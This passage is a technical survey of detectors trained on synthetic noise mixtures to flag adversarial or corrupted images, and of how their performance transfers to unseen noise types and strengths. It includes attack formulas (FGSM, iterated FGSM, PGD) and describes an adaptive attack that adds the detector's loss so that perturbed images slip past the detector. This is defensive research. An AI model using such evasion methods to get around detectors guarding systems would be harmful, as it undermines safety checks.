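# Training Detectors on Mixtures of Synthetic Noise When the Test-Time Corruption Is Unknown

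## What a noise-trained detector does and when noise counts as unseen

A noise-trained detector is a model, usually a neural network, that takes in an image and outputs the probability that it contains added noise, whether from random damage or a deliberate attack. It usually guards an image classifier, the network that names the object in a picture, because small pixel changes, often too faint for a person to see, can make the classifier give a confident wrong answer. When the detector flags an image, the system using the classifier can switch to a safer option. For semi-autonomous machines, *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (Metzen, Genewein and colleagues, 2017) suggests switching off autonomous operation and calling a human.

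Designers need noisy examples to train a detector, and they mostly make them by adding synthetic noise to clean images. Synthetic noise means perturbations generated by a known formula or algorithm. *FeatureLens* (2025), which presents a detector for attacked images, warns that the noise a detector encounters in use is likely to differ a good deal from its training noise. According to *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026), the performance of detectors built this way depends strongly on which attacks produced their training data. An obvious remedy is to train on a mixture of noise types and strengths. The training mixture is the set of types and strengths used in training, with the probability of sampling each. Its coverage is the range of test noises on which the resulting detector still performs acceptably.

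### From clean images to a threshold

Metzen and colleagues set out the basic recipe. They first trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, where it reached 91.3% accuracy. For each of 45,000 training images they then generated an attacked copy. The originals got the label 0 and the copies the label 1, which gave a balanced set of twice the original size. They froze the classifier and attached a small second network to one of its inner layers. This second network is the detector. It outputs a number p between 0 and 1, and training adjusts its weights to lower the cross-entropy

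L = −[ y·log p + (1 − y)·log(1 − p) ],

averaged over all images, where y is the label. A clean image costs −log(1 − p) and a noisy one −log p, so the loss is small only when p is near 0 on the originals and near 1 on the copies. The formula contains no notion of noise in general. Any feature that separates these copies from these originals lowers the loss, including one that exists only in the noise the designers happened to choose.

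Detectors differ in what they take as input. Gong, Wang and Ku (2017), in *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*, trained a separate binary network on the images. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, started from a frozen vision-language model, a network that scores how well an image matches a text. They condensed its responses to 70 general prompts into 43 numbers and trained a small network on those. The labels and the cross-entropy loss are the same as before, with a small added term that pushes the scores of clean and attacked images apart.

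The last step is to set a threshold τ, and the system flags every image that scores above it. Vashagh and Razavi-Far choose τ using validation data. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) argues for using clean images alone, because nobody knows in advance what the attacks will look like. Its detector selects attack-related features by comparing averages, without cross-entropy training, but its thresholding method would suit any detector. The method scores a held-out set of clean images and sets τ at the 98th percentile of those scores, for a target false-alarm rate of 2%. The held-out set had 100 images, so about two of them determine the threshold, and the true false-alarm rate could easily be some way from the target.

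### The noise formulas

In the formulas below x is the clean image, with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and x′ is the noisy one.

| Noise | Formula | What it looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | x′ = x + σz, with z from a standard normal distribution for each pixel | Fine grain everywhere, with an occasional large jump |
| Uniform | x′ = x + u, with u anywhere between −a and a | Similar grain, but no pixel moves farther than a |
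| Salt-and-pepper | x′ = 0 or 1 with probability q, otherwise x′ = x | Black and white dots on an otherwise intact image |
| Speckle | x′ = x + x·n, with n random around zero | Grain that is heavy in bright areas and absent in black ones |
| Gradient-sign (FGSM) | x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)) | A faint texture in which each pixel moves up or down by ε |
| Iterated FGSM | xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₖ, y))), starting at x₀ = x | A faint texture with changes of any size up to ε |

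The random noises imitate physical faults. *A Review Paper* (2015), a survey of image noise models, traces Gaussian noise to the thermal vibration of atoms, among other sources. Salt-and-pepper noise comes from broken sensor elements, faulty memory and timing errors, according to *Comparative Performance Analysis of Image De-noising Techniques* (2019), and speckle comes from interference in laser, acoustic and radar imaging. Unlike the others, speckle multiplies the pixel values, according to *Image Restoration* (2024). Noise strength means something slightly different in each row. Uniform noise has a standard deviation of a/√3, so one can match it to a Gaussian with the same σ. The natural way to set the strength of salt-and-pepper noise is by the share of pixels it affects.

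*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). For each pixel, the gradient ∇ₓJ gives the direction of change that would raise J, the attacked classifier's loss on the true label. FGSM moves every pixel by ε in that direction. The iterated version takes smaller steps of size α, recomputes the gradient after each one, and clips the result so that no pixel ends up more than ε from its original value. Metzen and colleagues used ten steps. Projected gradient descent (PGD), in its common form, is the same procedure from a random starting point.

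A designer can generate Gaussian noise without seeing the image, but gradient-sign noise (FGSM) depends on the image, its label and a particular model, so the same formula at the same ε gives different noise when the model changes. Goodfellow and colleagues compared two classifiers of handwritten digits from MNIST, one ordinary and one trained on FGSM noise. The ordinary classifier misread 89.4% of images attacked using its own gradient, but only 40.9% of those attacked using the other classifier's. The entry "FGSM, ε = 0.25" in a training mixture is therefore incomplete without the name of the model attacked.

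Noise aimed at a model can change its output far more than random noise of the same size. For a single linear unit with n input weights of average size m, Goodfellow and colleagues showed that FGSM noise shifts the output by ε·m·n, because the change to every pixel moves the output in the same direction. Random changes of ±ε partly cancel, so for weights of similar size their typical effect grows only with the square root of n. On a 784-pixel MNIST digit, the FGSM shift is 28 times as large as the typical random one.

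### Misses, false alarms and AUROC

A detector's miss rate is the share of noisy images that score at or below the threshold τ and so pass as clean. Its false positive rate is the share of clean images that score above τ and so get flagged. Lowering τ reduces misses but increases false positives, so many researchers report AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, interpret AUROC as the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. A detector that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5, and one that separates the two groups perfectly has an AUROC of 1.

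A detector can have a good AUROC and still miss most noisy images when deployed. Suppose the scores of clean images are normally distributed, those of noisy images have the same distribution shifted up by 1.5 standard deviations, and τ gives 2% false positives. The AUROC is then 0.86, but the detector misses 71% of noisy images.

The false positive rate depends on the detector, the threshold τ and the clean images, not on the test noise. If those three stay the same, a new noise can change only the miss rate. Gong and colleagues, for example, trained a CIFAR-10 detector on FGSM noise at ε = 0.03 and tested it at four strengths. It caught every attacked image at 0.3 and 0.1, 99.97% at 0.03, and 0.3% at 0.01. It passed 99.96% of clean images throughout, so the false positive rate alone would not have revealed the failure at 0.01.

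A detector's false alarm rate can also change when the clean images at test time differ from those used to build it. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* includes a comparison method that measures how close a model's internal state is to the average state for clean images and for attacked ones. The method caught 87% of attacked images when those averages were built with examples of the test attack, but only 4% when they were built with examples of an older attack. It flagged no clean images in either case. When the examples and the threshold came from medical images and the test used ordinary photographs, it caught every attacked image, but its precision, the share of flagged images that really were attacked, fell to 50.7%. That is about 97 false alarms on a test of 100 clean and 100 attacked images.

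### The generalisation gap

A low score on unseen noise may mean that the training mixture left something out, or that the noise is hard for any detector to detect. Comparing the detector's score with that of a specialist, a model trained on exactly that noise, helps distinguish the two. The generalisation gap on a noise is the specialist's score minus the score of a model that was never trained on that noise.

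Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained one detector on PGD and a specialist detector for each attack. The table gives AUROC in percent for one of their set-ups, on Tiny-ImageNet photographs. MI-FGSM is iterated FGSM with momentum, CW uses optimisation to search for a small perturbation that changes the answer, Flow bends the image instead of altering pixel values directly, and AutoAttack is an automated set of attacks.

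| Test attack | Specialist | PGD-trained detector | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CW | 91.68 | 91.50 | 0.18 |
| MI-FGSM | 94.65 | 92.80 | 1.85 |
| Flow | 99.17 | 91.30 | 7.87 |
| AutoAttack | 91.04 | 92.20 | −1.16 |

The PGD-trained detector scored 94.65 on PGD and just over three points lower on both CW and Flow. A detector trained on CW did only slightly better on CW, but one trained on Flow did almost eight points better on Flow. The gap also depends on the whole set-up, not just the pair of attacks. On CIFAR-10 with a different image encoder, the gap between PGD training and CW was 9.24 points.

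The specialist is a useful comparison, but its score is not an upper limit, as the negative entry for AutoAttack suggests. In the same Tiny-ImageNet set-up, a baseline that uses only the classifier's confidence, with no noise training, scored 99.50 on CW. CW was therefore easy to detect there, though not for this kind of detector, so the small gap of 0.18 may be due as much to a weak specialist as to good transfer.

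Research on classifiers expresses the same idea as a ratio. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) adds up a model's accuracy over six strengths of an attack and divides by the sum of the best accuracies that training on that attack achieves at each strength. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) likewise divides by the accuracy of the best model for each attack. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2018) divides a model's errors on ImageNet-C, a benchmark of 15 corruptions at five severities, by those of an old network, AlexNet. This corrects for difficulty, but AlexNet never trained on the corruptions, so the ratio doesn't show how much better a model trained on them would do.

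### Three kinds of novelty

Noise is unseen when the training mixture lacked its type or its strength, so familiar noise on new photographs does not count. *NeuroTrace* (2026) trains one detector on a mixture of attacks, tests it on each of them, and states that this does not test generalisation to unseen attacks. *FeatureLens* tests that generalisation with 16 combinations in which no attack type occurs in both training and testing.

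Design choices can also leak information about the test corruption. Dai and colleagues count a perturbation as known if the learner may use it to select a model, even if it is absent from the training data. By that standard, some "unseen" results are weaker than they look. The sparse-autoencoder detector combines layers chosen after preliminary runs on an attack called FOA-Attack, which was later used as one of two unseen test attacks.

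Noise is least novel when it follows a familiar formula at a new strength, meaning a new value of σ or ε. Even this change can do harm, as in the drop from 99.97% to 0.3% that Gong and colleagues reported. Dai and colleagues measure its effect as the change in accuracy per unit of change in attack strength, reasoning that a model prepared for perturbations up to size 0.50 should not fail at 0.51.

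A new type of noise is one generated by a different formula from the training noise. Gong and colleagues found that a detector trained on FGSM exceeded 99% accuracy on FGSM but did poorly on JSMA, an attack that alters one pixel at a time, and that the reverse was also true. Metzen and colleagues, working with ten classes of ImageNet photographs, trained a detector on FGSM and tested it on DeepFool, which looks for the shortest path across the classifier's decision boundary. Its accuracy was 61%, compared with 85% for a detector trained on DeepFool and 50% for guessing. But accuracy does not always drop much when the attack has a different name. Their detector for iterated FGSM scored 88% on the one-step version, compared with 89% for a detector trained on that version.

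The third possibility is noise made by someone who knows the detector. Metzen and colleagues built such an attack by adding the detector's loss to the iterated formula:

xₖ₊₁ = clip( xₖ + α·[ (1 − λ)·sign(∇ₓJ_classifier) + λ·sign(∇ₓJ_detector) ] ).

Each step now raises both the classifier's loss and the detector's loss for the label "attacked", which drives p down. The weight λ sets the balance between the two losses. At λ = 0.3 and 0.4, the detector's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was close to chance while the classifier got fewer than 30% of the images right. A detector trained on noise of this kind, recomputed at every training step, stayed above 70% accuracy for every λ. Gong and colleagues, however, had reported that their own detector still flagged every attacked image after they perturbed the images a second time, now against the detector. Their result shows that one particular attack failed.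 The attack by Metzen and colleagues, which works on both networks at once, is the more demanding test.

No list of types and strengths can include this noise ahead of time, because the attacker can compute it only once the detector exists. The generalisation gap is also hard to measure, because the attacker recomputes the noise whenever the detector is retrained, so the specialist and the original model are never tested on the same images.

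### Detectors and noise-trained classifiers

Much of the evidence on unseen noise comes from noise-trained classifiers, which are trained to identify the object in a noisy image. They take the same inputs as a detector, but the labels differ. A noisy image of a cat is labeled "cat" for the classifier and 1 for the detector. An ideal classifier therefore gives the same output for a clean image x and its noisy version x′, while an ideal detector outputs 0 for x and 1 for x′.

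Both learn their features from the training noise, and features that fit one noise may be useless on the next. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), classifiers trained on uniform noise stayed near chance on salt-and-pepper noise, and vice versa. Evidently they had learned to cope with one particular noise, not with noisy pixels in general. We can reasonably suspect, but not conclude, that a detector trained the same way has the same limitation, because it might get by on something crude, such as unusually large differences between neighbouring pixels, which would not help a classifier tell a cat from a dog.

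Weak noise is easier for a classifier to handle but harder for a detector to catch. Metzen and colleagues observed that a larger ε generally lowers the classifier's accuracy and makes the attack easier to detect. Whether a given noise should trigger an alarm is also a design decision. The detector in *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026), for example, is meant to let Gaussian noise pass because it counts as harmless.

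Goodfellow and colleagues' classifier trained on gradient-sign (FGSM) noise got 82.1% of FGSM images right, while classifiers trained on random noise within the same ε got 13.8% and 9.6%. These gaps of 68 and 72 points are far larger than any in the table above, but the classifiers were probably not tested on the same perturbations. Tests of this sort normally compute the noise from the gradient of whichever classifier is under test. When two detectors guard the same frozen classifier, the noise comes from that classifier's gradient, so both detectors receive identical images.

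## Why a detector trained on one noise misses others

Cross-entropy training places the detector's boundary somewhere between the training noise and the clean images, and it doesn't reward features that would help only with other noises. A new noise may raise the detector's score but not enough to reach the threshold, in which case a lower threshold would help. If the new noise leaves the score unchanged or reduces it, the detector needs a different feature.

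### A detector with a single feature

Suppose a detector examines 100 pixels. For each one it computes a residual r, the difference between the pixel and the value its neighbours would suggest. Its score is the average squared residual:

S = (r₁² + r₂² + … + r₁₀₀²) / 100.

Assume the residuals of a clean image are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. Adding independent noise with standard deviation σ to the residuals raises their variance to v = 1 + σ². In the normal approximation, S has mean v and standard deviation v·√(2/100), or about 0.141v.

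The designer trains on noise with σ = 1, so v = 2. Clean scores have mean 1 and standard deviation 0.141, and noisy scores have mean 2 and standard deviation 0.283. The two kinds of error balance when the threshold τ lies equally many standard deviations from both means:

(τ − 1) / 0.141 = (2 − τ) / 0.283, which gives τ = 4/3, or about 1.33.

The threshold is 2.36 standard deviations from each mean, so the detector flags 0.9% of clean images and misses 0.9% of noisy ones. Minimising the cross-entropy would put p = 0.5 at a score of 1.39, close to this threshold.

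The table shows how this detector performs on other noises. The last column gives results for a specialist, which uses the same score S but sets its threshold by balancing errors on the test noise.

| Test images | Mean of S | Flagged by the detector trained on σ = 1 | Flagged by a specialist (and its false positive rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, σ = 1 | 2 | 99.1% | 99.1% (0.9%) |
| Noise, σ = 2 | 5 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% (near 0) |
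| Noise, σ = 0.3 | 1.09 | 6% | 62% (38%) |
| Blur that halves the residual variance | 0.5 | 0% | 99.1% (0.9%) |

Blur smooths away fine variation, so blurred images score lower than clean ones and the detector passes all of them as clean. But this blur is exactly as easy to detect as the training noise. A detector trained on blur would flag scores below 0.67, wrongly flagging 0.9% of clean images and missing 0.9% of blurred ones. The 99-point gap in detection rate between the two detectors is due entirely to the choice of training noise.

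The specialist catches 62% of images with the weak noise only by also flagging 38% of clean images. With 100 normally distributed residuals, S contains all the information that helps distinguish images with this noise from clean ones, so at a false positive rate of 0.9%, no other detector using the same residuals could catch more than about 6% of them.

A larger image makes weak noise far easier to detect, but the detector trained on σ = 1 gets worse at detecting it. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values. The balanced threshold stays at 1.33, since the number of pixels cancels out of the equation, but the scores cluster much more tightly around their means. Images with σ = 0.3 still average 1.09, with a standard deviation of only 0.028, so practically none of them reaches 1.33. Yet the AUROC is 0.99, and a threshold of 1.05, which 2% of clean images exceed,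 would catch 91% of the noisy ones.

Real detectors use scores like S even though real images don't have independent, normal residuals. Corbino (2026), in *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations*, divides the gradient energy of an image, roughly the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels, by the sum of its squared pixel values. The detector's threshold comes from clean images alone, so it needs no training noise. On a photograph of peppers, FGSM at ε = 16/255 raised the score to 4.1 to 5.0 times its clean value, depending on the order of the gradient approximation, and PGD at the same ε raised it to 1.9 to 2.2 times. A smooth wave with the same largest change per pixel left the score within 1% of the clean value, so no sensible threshold would catch it. A picture of gravel has far more gradient energy than one of the sky, but the demonstration covers only one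 image, so it doesn't show how much the score varies among clean photographs.

### The clean class as a default

Unlike the detector in the example, a neural network can choose among many features. Research on detectors of computer-generated images, which look for signs of a generator instead of added noise, suggests how it chooses. In *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models*, Ojha, Li and Lee (2023) examined a network trained to distinguish real photographs from the output of ProGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN). The network recognised more than 98% of real photographs in every test. It caught 63% and 59% of the images from two other GANs, but only 3% to 5% of images from two diffusion models and DALL-E, which generate images in other ways.

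When Ojha and colleagues plotted the network's internal features, the ProGAN images formed one tight cluster, while real photographs and diffusion images lay together in another. They call the real class a "sink" because the network had learned to spot ProGAN's traces and labelled everything else real. They suspect that it relied on a repeating high-frequency pattern that GANs leave in their images, because such a pattern is easier to learn than all the ways a photograph can be real.

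Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Orthogonal Subspace Decomposition for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*, saw the same imbalance develop during training. Within a few iterations, their baseline detector had almost no loss on the fake images, while its loss on the real ones was about 100 times as large. Two directions accounted for nearly all the variation in its features. The researchers attribute this to the training data, in which the fakes come from a few similar methods and the real images vary much more.

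A noise detector probably needs even less to learn what clean images look like. Each training image usually appears once clean and once noisy, so the detector can't use the image's subject to tell the two versions apart and must rely on traces of the noise. If it then classifies every image without those traces as clean, it will miss any noise that leaves different traces.

How well a detector generalizes also depends on the features it starts from. Ojha and colleagues kept the ProGAN training images but replaced the learned features with those of CLIP, a network trained on 400 million image-text pairs. They kept CLIP frozen and trained only a final linear layer. Accuracy on images from unseen diffusion and autoregressive generators was 23 percentage points higher than with the earlier network.

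Attack detectors also vary in how well they catch attacks they weren't trained on. *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics* (2023) compares detectors trained only on a one-step gradient attack. One existing detector caught only variants of that attack, while the paper's own detector caught more than 90% of successful attacks in most tests, including some on attacks very different from the training attack. *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) reported 99.80% average accuracy on other gradient-based attacks after training on FGSM alone, although its detector did less well on the TIPIM attack.

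### All or nothing on CIFAR-10

The larger-image example resembles the sharp drop that Gong and colleagues found in 2017. Their detector, trained on FGSM attacks at ε = 0.03, missed nearly every image attacked at ε = 0.01. Results on MNIST and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, were similar. In all their experiments, the detection rate was close to either 100% or zero.

The one-feature detector would behave in much the same way. Reducing ε to a third reduces the variance of the perturbation to a ninth. If σ = 1 stands for ε = 0.03, then ε = 0.01 corresponds to σ = 1/3 and an average score of 1.11. On an image with 3,072 values, the threshold of 1.33 is almost eight standard deviations above that average, so practically every image passes undetected. A network's features are more complicated than S, but a detector trained at ε = 0.03 can fail at 0.01 simply because training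 left the boundary well above the scores of weaker noise, even if it learned nothing specific to 0.03.

Gong and colleagues reported accuracy but no AUROC, so we can't tell from their result whether weakly attacked images still scored higher than clean ones. If so, a lower threshold might have let the detector catch them. The detector trained at ε = 0.03 also flagged the images made at 0.1 and 0.3. Gong and colleagues suggested that attacked images made with a small ε are a superset of those made with a larger one, but this can't be literally true, since FGSM turns the same photograph into a different image at each strength. They also reported similar results for noise-trained classifiers.

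Their FGSM detector also did poorly on JSMA attacks, and their JSMA detector did poorly on FGSM attacks. JSMA repeatedly alters the pixel that best raises the score of the attacker's target class while lowering the scores of the other classes. It therefore changes few pixels, while FGSM changes nearly all of them.

The 100-pixel example shows how a feature that suits dense noise can miss isolated spikes, and vice versa. Suppose an attack moves one residual by 5 and leaves the other 99 unchanged. The average squared residual rises by only 25/100, to 1.25, and the detector trained on dense noise catches about 32% of these images. A detector trained on such spikes would do better to use the largest residual. If it flags any image with a residual beyond ±4, it catches 84% of the spikes, with 0.6% false positives. But it catches only 37% of the images with dense noise at σ = 1, while the averaging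 detector catches 99% of them.

Gong and colleagues compared the distance between FGSM and JSMA images to the distance between CIFAR-10 and SVHN. A detector trained on both attacks exceeded 99% accuracy on each, so one network can learn features for both, but training on one attack doesn't require it to. Detection did transfer between FGSM and TGSM, a version that steers the classifier towards a chosen wrong class. Both attacks move each pixel by ±ε despite their different aims, which suggests that the form of the perturbation affected detection more than its purpose.

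### Transfer between strengths

Metzen and colleagues tested transfer more systematically. Their CIFAR-10 classifier was a 32-layer residual network, and the detector was a small convolutional network that branched off at one of several depths. A middle layer worked best for detecting FGSM and iterated FGSM. At that depth, the classifier has already extracted fairly abstract features but still keeps the full resolution of the image. DeepFool was easiest to detect from a deeper layer. They used these positions when they tested each detector on other noise.

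On CIFAR-10, the attacks with a per-pixel limit changed each colour value by at most ε, which ranged from 1 to 4 on the usual 0 to 255 scale. Detectors trained at a small ε worked reasonably well at a large one, but not the other way round. The ten-class ImageNet experiment gave much the same result with larger images and a different classifier, VGG16.

One ImageNet attack was an exception to the pattern. It was a version of the iterated attack that limits the perturbation's ℓ2 size (the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes) instead of its ℓ∞ size (the largest single change). When the limit was 400, a detector trained on exactly this noise did no better than chance, while one trained at 1,200 reached 78% accuracy on it, a generalisation gap of about −28 points. The weak noise was therefore detectable, but the detector trained on it had failed to learn from it. Metzen and colleagues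 suspect that the optimisation got stuck because the signal was so faint.

In the one-feature example, training on weak noise causes a different problem, false positives. With 100 pixels, a detector trained on σ = 0.3 has a threshold of 1.04. It detects nearly all noise with σ of 1 or more but also flags 38% of clean images.

### Transfer between attacks

The next table gives the accuracy of Metzen and colleagues' ImageNet detectors on all five attacks. Each column is one detector, and 0.50 is chance. The bold diagonal shows each detector's accuracy on the attack it was trained on.

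| Test attack | Trained on FGSM | Trained on iterated (ℓ∞) | Trained on iterated (ℓ2) | Trained on DeepFool (ℓ2) | Trained on DeepFool (ℓ∞) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | **0.89** | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Iterated (ℓ∞) | 0.84 | **0.87** | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Iterated (ℓ2) | 0.66 | 0.74 | **0.90** | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| DeepFool (ℓ2) | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.78 | **0.85** | 0.81 |
| DeepFool (ℓ∞) | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.83 | **0.91** |

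The detector trained on FGSM did worst on DeepFool (ℓ2). The one trained on DeepFool (ℓ∞) scored between 0.81 and 0.91 on all five attacks, and was never more than four points behind the detector trained on the attack being tested. It matched the FGSM detector on FGSM, and on iterated FGSM (ℓ∞) it scored two points higher than the detector trained on that attack. But the test set had only 500 photographs and their attacked copies, so a two-point difference could easily be chance.

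Metzen and colleagues conclude that transfer works best between similar attacks and from stronger attacks to weaker ones. *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations with Saliency* (2018) likewise reports that a detector trained on strong attacks did well on weak ones. These findings are consistent with the results for noise strength, where training on weak noise worked better. A strong attack is one that fools the classifier and is hard to detect, and such attacks tend to make small changes, so in both cases the fainter training noise is usually better. DeepFool, for instance, stops as soon as the classifier changes its answer, while FGSM changes nearly every pixel by the full ε even when a smaller change would fool the classifier. In Corbino's demonstration, PGD made the classifier give a wrong answer with almost complete confidence, yet it raised the detector's score less than half as much as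 FGSM did.

Training on small changes helps a detector catch larger ones only if the larger ones resemble them. Metzen and colleagues argue that these attacks push an image out of the region where natural images lie, towards a nearby boundary between classes, and that a detector could learn the directions of those pushes. All five attacks used gradients from the same frozen classifier, so they may well have pushed in similar directions. If so, a detector that recognises a short push would also recognise a longer one. Metzen and colleagues think transfer depends mainly on whether different attacks consistently produce similar perturbations out of the many possible.

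The results for the detector trained on the iterated ℓ2 attack suggest that noise size alone is an unreliable guide to what a detector will miss. It scored 0.90 on its own attack but only 0.63 on FGSM and 0.61 on iterated FGSM (ℓ∞), although all three attacks follow the gradient of the same classifier. FGSM changes every pixel by the same amount, while the ℓ2 attack keeps the relative sizes of the gradient values and so concentrates the change where the gradient is large. The detector may have learned to detect that unevenness. But this can be only part of the explanation, because the detector trained on DeepFool (ℓ2), which also changes pixels unevenly, did well on both FGSM attacks.

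The results on CIFAR-10 differed from those on ImageNet. As expected, detectors trained on the iterated attack worked well on FGSM, but those trained on FGSM failed on the iterated attack. Detectors also transferred well between the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ versions of each attack, which they had not done for the iterated attack on ImageNet. Detectors trained on DeepFool had worked on the widest range of attacks on ImageNet, but on CIFAR-10 they did poorly on the other attacks, while those trained on the iterated attack did fairly well on DeepFool.

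The position of the detectors might explain this reversal. On CIFAR-10 the DeepFool detectors branched off at a deeper layer than the rest and so received different features, whereas on ImageNet every detector branched off at the same layer. Metzen and colleagues did not repeat the CIFAR-10 transfer test with all detectors at one depth, so the effect of the attack can't be separated from the effect of the layer. The evidence for the rule that stronger attacks make better training noise comes mainly from the ImageNet table, which covers one classifier and ten classes.

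### Wrong threshold or wrong feature

Sterneck, Moitra and Panda (2021), in *Noise Sensitivity-Based Energy Efficient and Robust Adversary Detection in Neural Networks*, used a similar detector, a small network attached to an inner layer of a classifier. They chose a layer whose values changed a lot under attack. On CIFAR-10 they trained five detectors, each on a different version of PGD, from 7 steps with ε = 0.125 to 200 steps with ε = 8, and tested each detector on all five versions.

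With VGG19 as the classifier, the detector trained on the weakest attack had an AUROC of 1.000 on every test. As the training attack grew stronger, AUROC on the weakest attack fell from 1.000 to 0.996, then 0.901, 0.743 and 0.618. All five detectors still scored 1.000 on the three strongest attacks. With ResNet18 as the classifier, the two detectors trained at ε = 8 had an AUROC of exactly 0.500 on the weakest attack, perhaps because they gave the same score to every clean and weakly attacked image.

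Sterneck and colleagues explain that the strength of the training attack sets a threshold for how disturbed the classifier's inner values must be for detection, so weaker attacks pass as clean. One of their results fits this explanation closely. A detector trained on FGSM at ε = 3 and tested on the weakest PGD had an accuracy of 50.4%, close to guessing, but an AUROC of 0.999. About 99% of clean images scored below 0.001, while more than 99% of the attacked images it missed scored between 0.001 and the usual cut-off of 0.5. They estimate that a cut-off of 0.001 would have given more than 99% accuracy. This is the same situation as weak noise on the larger image in the one-feature example.

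A misplaced threshold cannot explain the AUROC values of 0.618 and 0.500, because AUROC does not depend on the threshold. Values this low mean that the scores themselves barely distinguish weakly attacked images from clean ones. Besides putting the boundary in the wrong place, training on strong noise had left the detector without a feature that responded to weak noise, presumably because a much cruder feature was enough to bring the loss close to zero.

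Sterneck and colleagues recommend considering weaker attacks for training, but even their detector trained on weak PGD failed in one test. On CIFAR-100, its AUROC was at least 0.999 when the attack used the gradient of the classifier being protected. When the attack used a substitute network's gradient, AUROC was 0.364 on the weakest version and 0 on the two strongest. An AUROC of 0 means every attacked image scored below every clean one, as blurred images nearly always do in the one-feature example. The false positive rate was also close to 100%. A new attack cannot change the scores of clean images, so either the cut-off was already badly placed or something else differed between the two tests. On CIFAR-10, the detector had an AUROC of 1 against the same kind of substitute attack at every strength.

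## When training noise covers test noise

A designer would like to know which noises a training mixture will cover before running any tests. Coverage is simple to prove when the test noise is a blend of the training noises. For other noises, theory gives only upper bounds on the extra error, and these are usually too loose to be useful on images. Researchers have therefore looked for similarity measures that predict test results, one based on spatial frequency and another on a network's internal features. They tested both on classifiers, so applying them to detectors takes some care.

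### Blends of training noises

Suppose a model has error rates R₁ to R_k on the k noises in its training mixture. For a detector the error rate is the miss rate, and for a noise-trained classifier it is the share of noisy images that it names wrongly. If each test image gets noise i with probability wᵢ, the error rate on the test is

R_test = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w_kR_k ≤ the largest Rᵢ,

because an average can't exceed its largest term. A detector that misses 2% of images with Gaussian noise and 10% of those with salt-and-pepper noise will miss 4% if three quarters of the noisy images are Gaussian, and at most 10% in any proportion. This holds for every network, as long as the Rᵢ are error rates on new images.

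A low average error can hide a high error on a rare noise. If the average is R and noise i makes up a share s of the mixture, the error on that noise can be as high as R/s. A detector with an average miss rate of 1% can therefore have a 20% miss rate on a noise with a 5% share. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) proves a related result about the amount of training data. For a noise with a 5% share, the result requires roughly 20 times as many examples as it would for training on that noise alone. The proof assumes that the model fits all its training examples perfectly.

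The blend argument covers fewer cases than it may seem to. Each image in a blend gets only one of the noises, so an image with both Gaussian grain and salt-and-pepper dots is outside the blend. Gaussian noise at σ = 0.11 is also not a blend of noise at σ = 0.10 and σ = 0.12. The norm of a noise pattern, the square root of its summed squares, is close to σ√n for n pixel values. On a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, that is about 5.5 at σ = 0.10, 6.1 at 0.11 and 6.7 at 0.12. No weighting of the noise at 0.10 and 0.12 produces many patterns with a norm near 6.1.

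### The total variation bound

For a noise outside the blend, one can ask how much it overlaps with the training noise. The total variation distance between two distributions P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of images A:

d_TV(P, Q) = sup_A |P(A) − Q(A)|.

The total variation distance, d_TV, is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. If A is the set of images that a detector passes as clean, its miss rates on the two noises are P(A) and Q(A), so they can't differ by more than d_TV. *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data* (2026) proves more generally that, for any loss between 0 and M, the average losses on the two noises differ by at most M·d_TV. The proof applies the same argument to the set of images whose loss exceeds t, for every t from 0 to M. For a loss between 0 and 1, the error on a new noise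 is therefore at most the worst training error plus the distance from the new noise to the nearest blend of the training noises.

This bound is almost always uninformative for images. In 3,072 dimensions, the norm of Gaussian noise averages 5.54 with a standard deviation of 0.07 at σ = 0.10, and 6.65 with a standard deviation of 0.08 at σ = 0.12. A cut-off of 6.05 is about seven standard deviations from both averages, so noisy copies of any one photograph at the two levels hardly overlap, and d_TV is practically 1. The bound would then hold even if the miss rate rose from 0 to 100%. Across many photographs the overlap may be larger, because natural grain can resemble noise, but it is hard to estimate.

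This distance is a poor guide to which test noise a detector will catch. On a 3,072-value image, the one-feature detector trained at σ = 1 catches noise at σ = 2 but misses noise at σ = 0.3, although d_TV from the training noise is close to 1 in both cases.

### The Wasserstein bound

The Wasserstein distance W takes into account how far apart the images are. It is the smallest average distance by which one must move the images of one distribution to turn it into the other. If moving an image by a distance d changes the loss by at most L·d, then

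|R_P − R_Q| ≤ L·W(P, Q).

Scaling every noise pattern up by a fifth turns noise at σ = 0.10 into noise at σ = 0.12 and moves each image by about 1.1, which is small compared with the norm of the noise. *On the Reliability of Generative Augmentation* (2026) proves a similar bound for adding generated images to a training set. The change in risk is at most proportional to both the generated images' share of the set and their distance from the real images.

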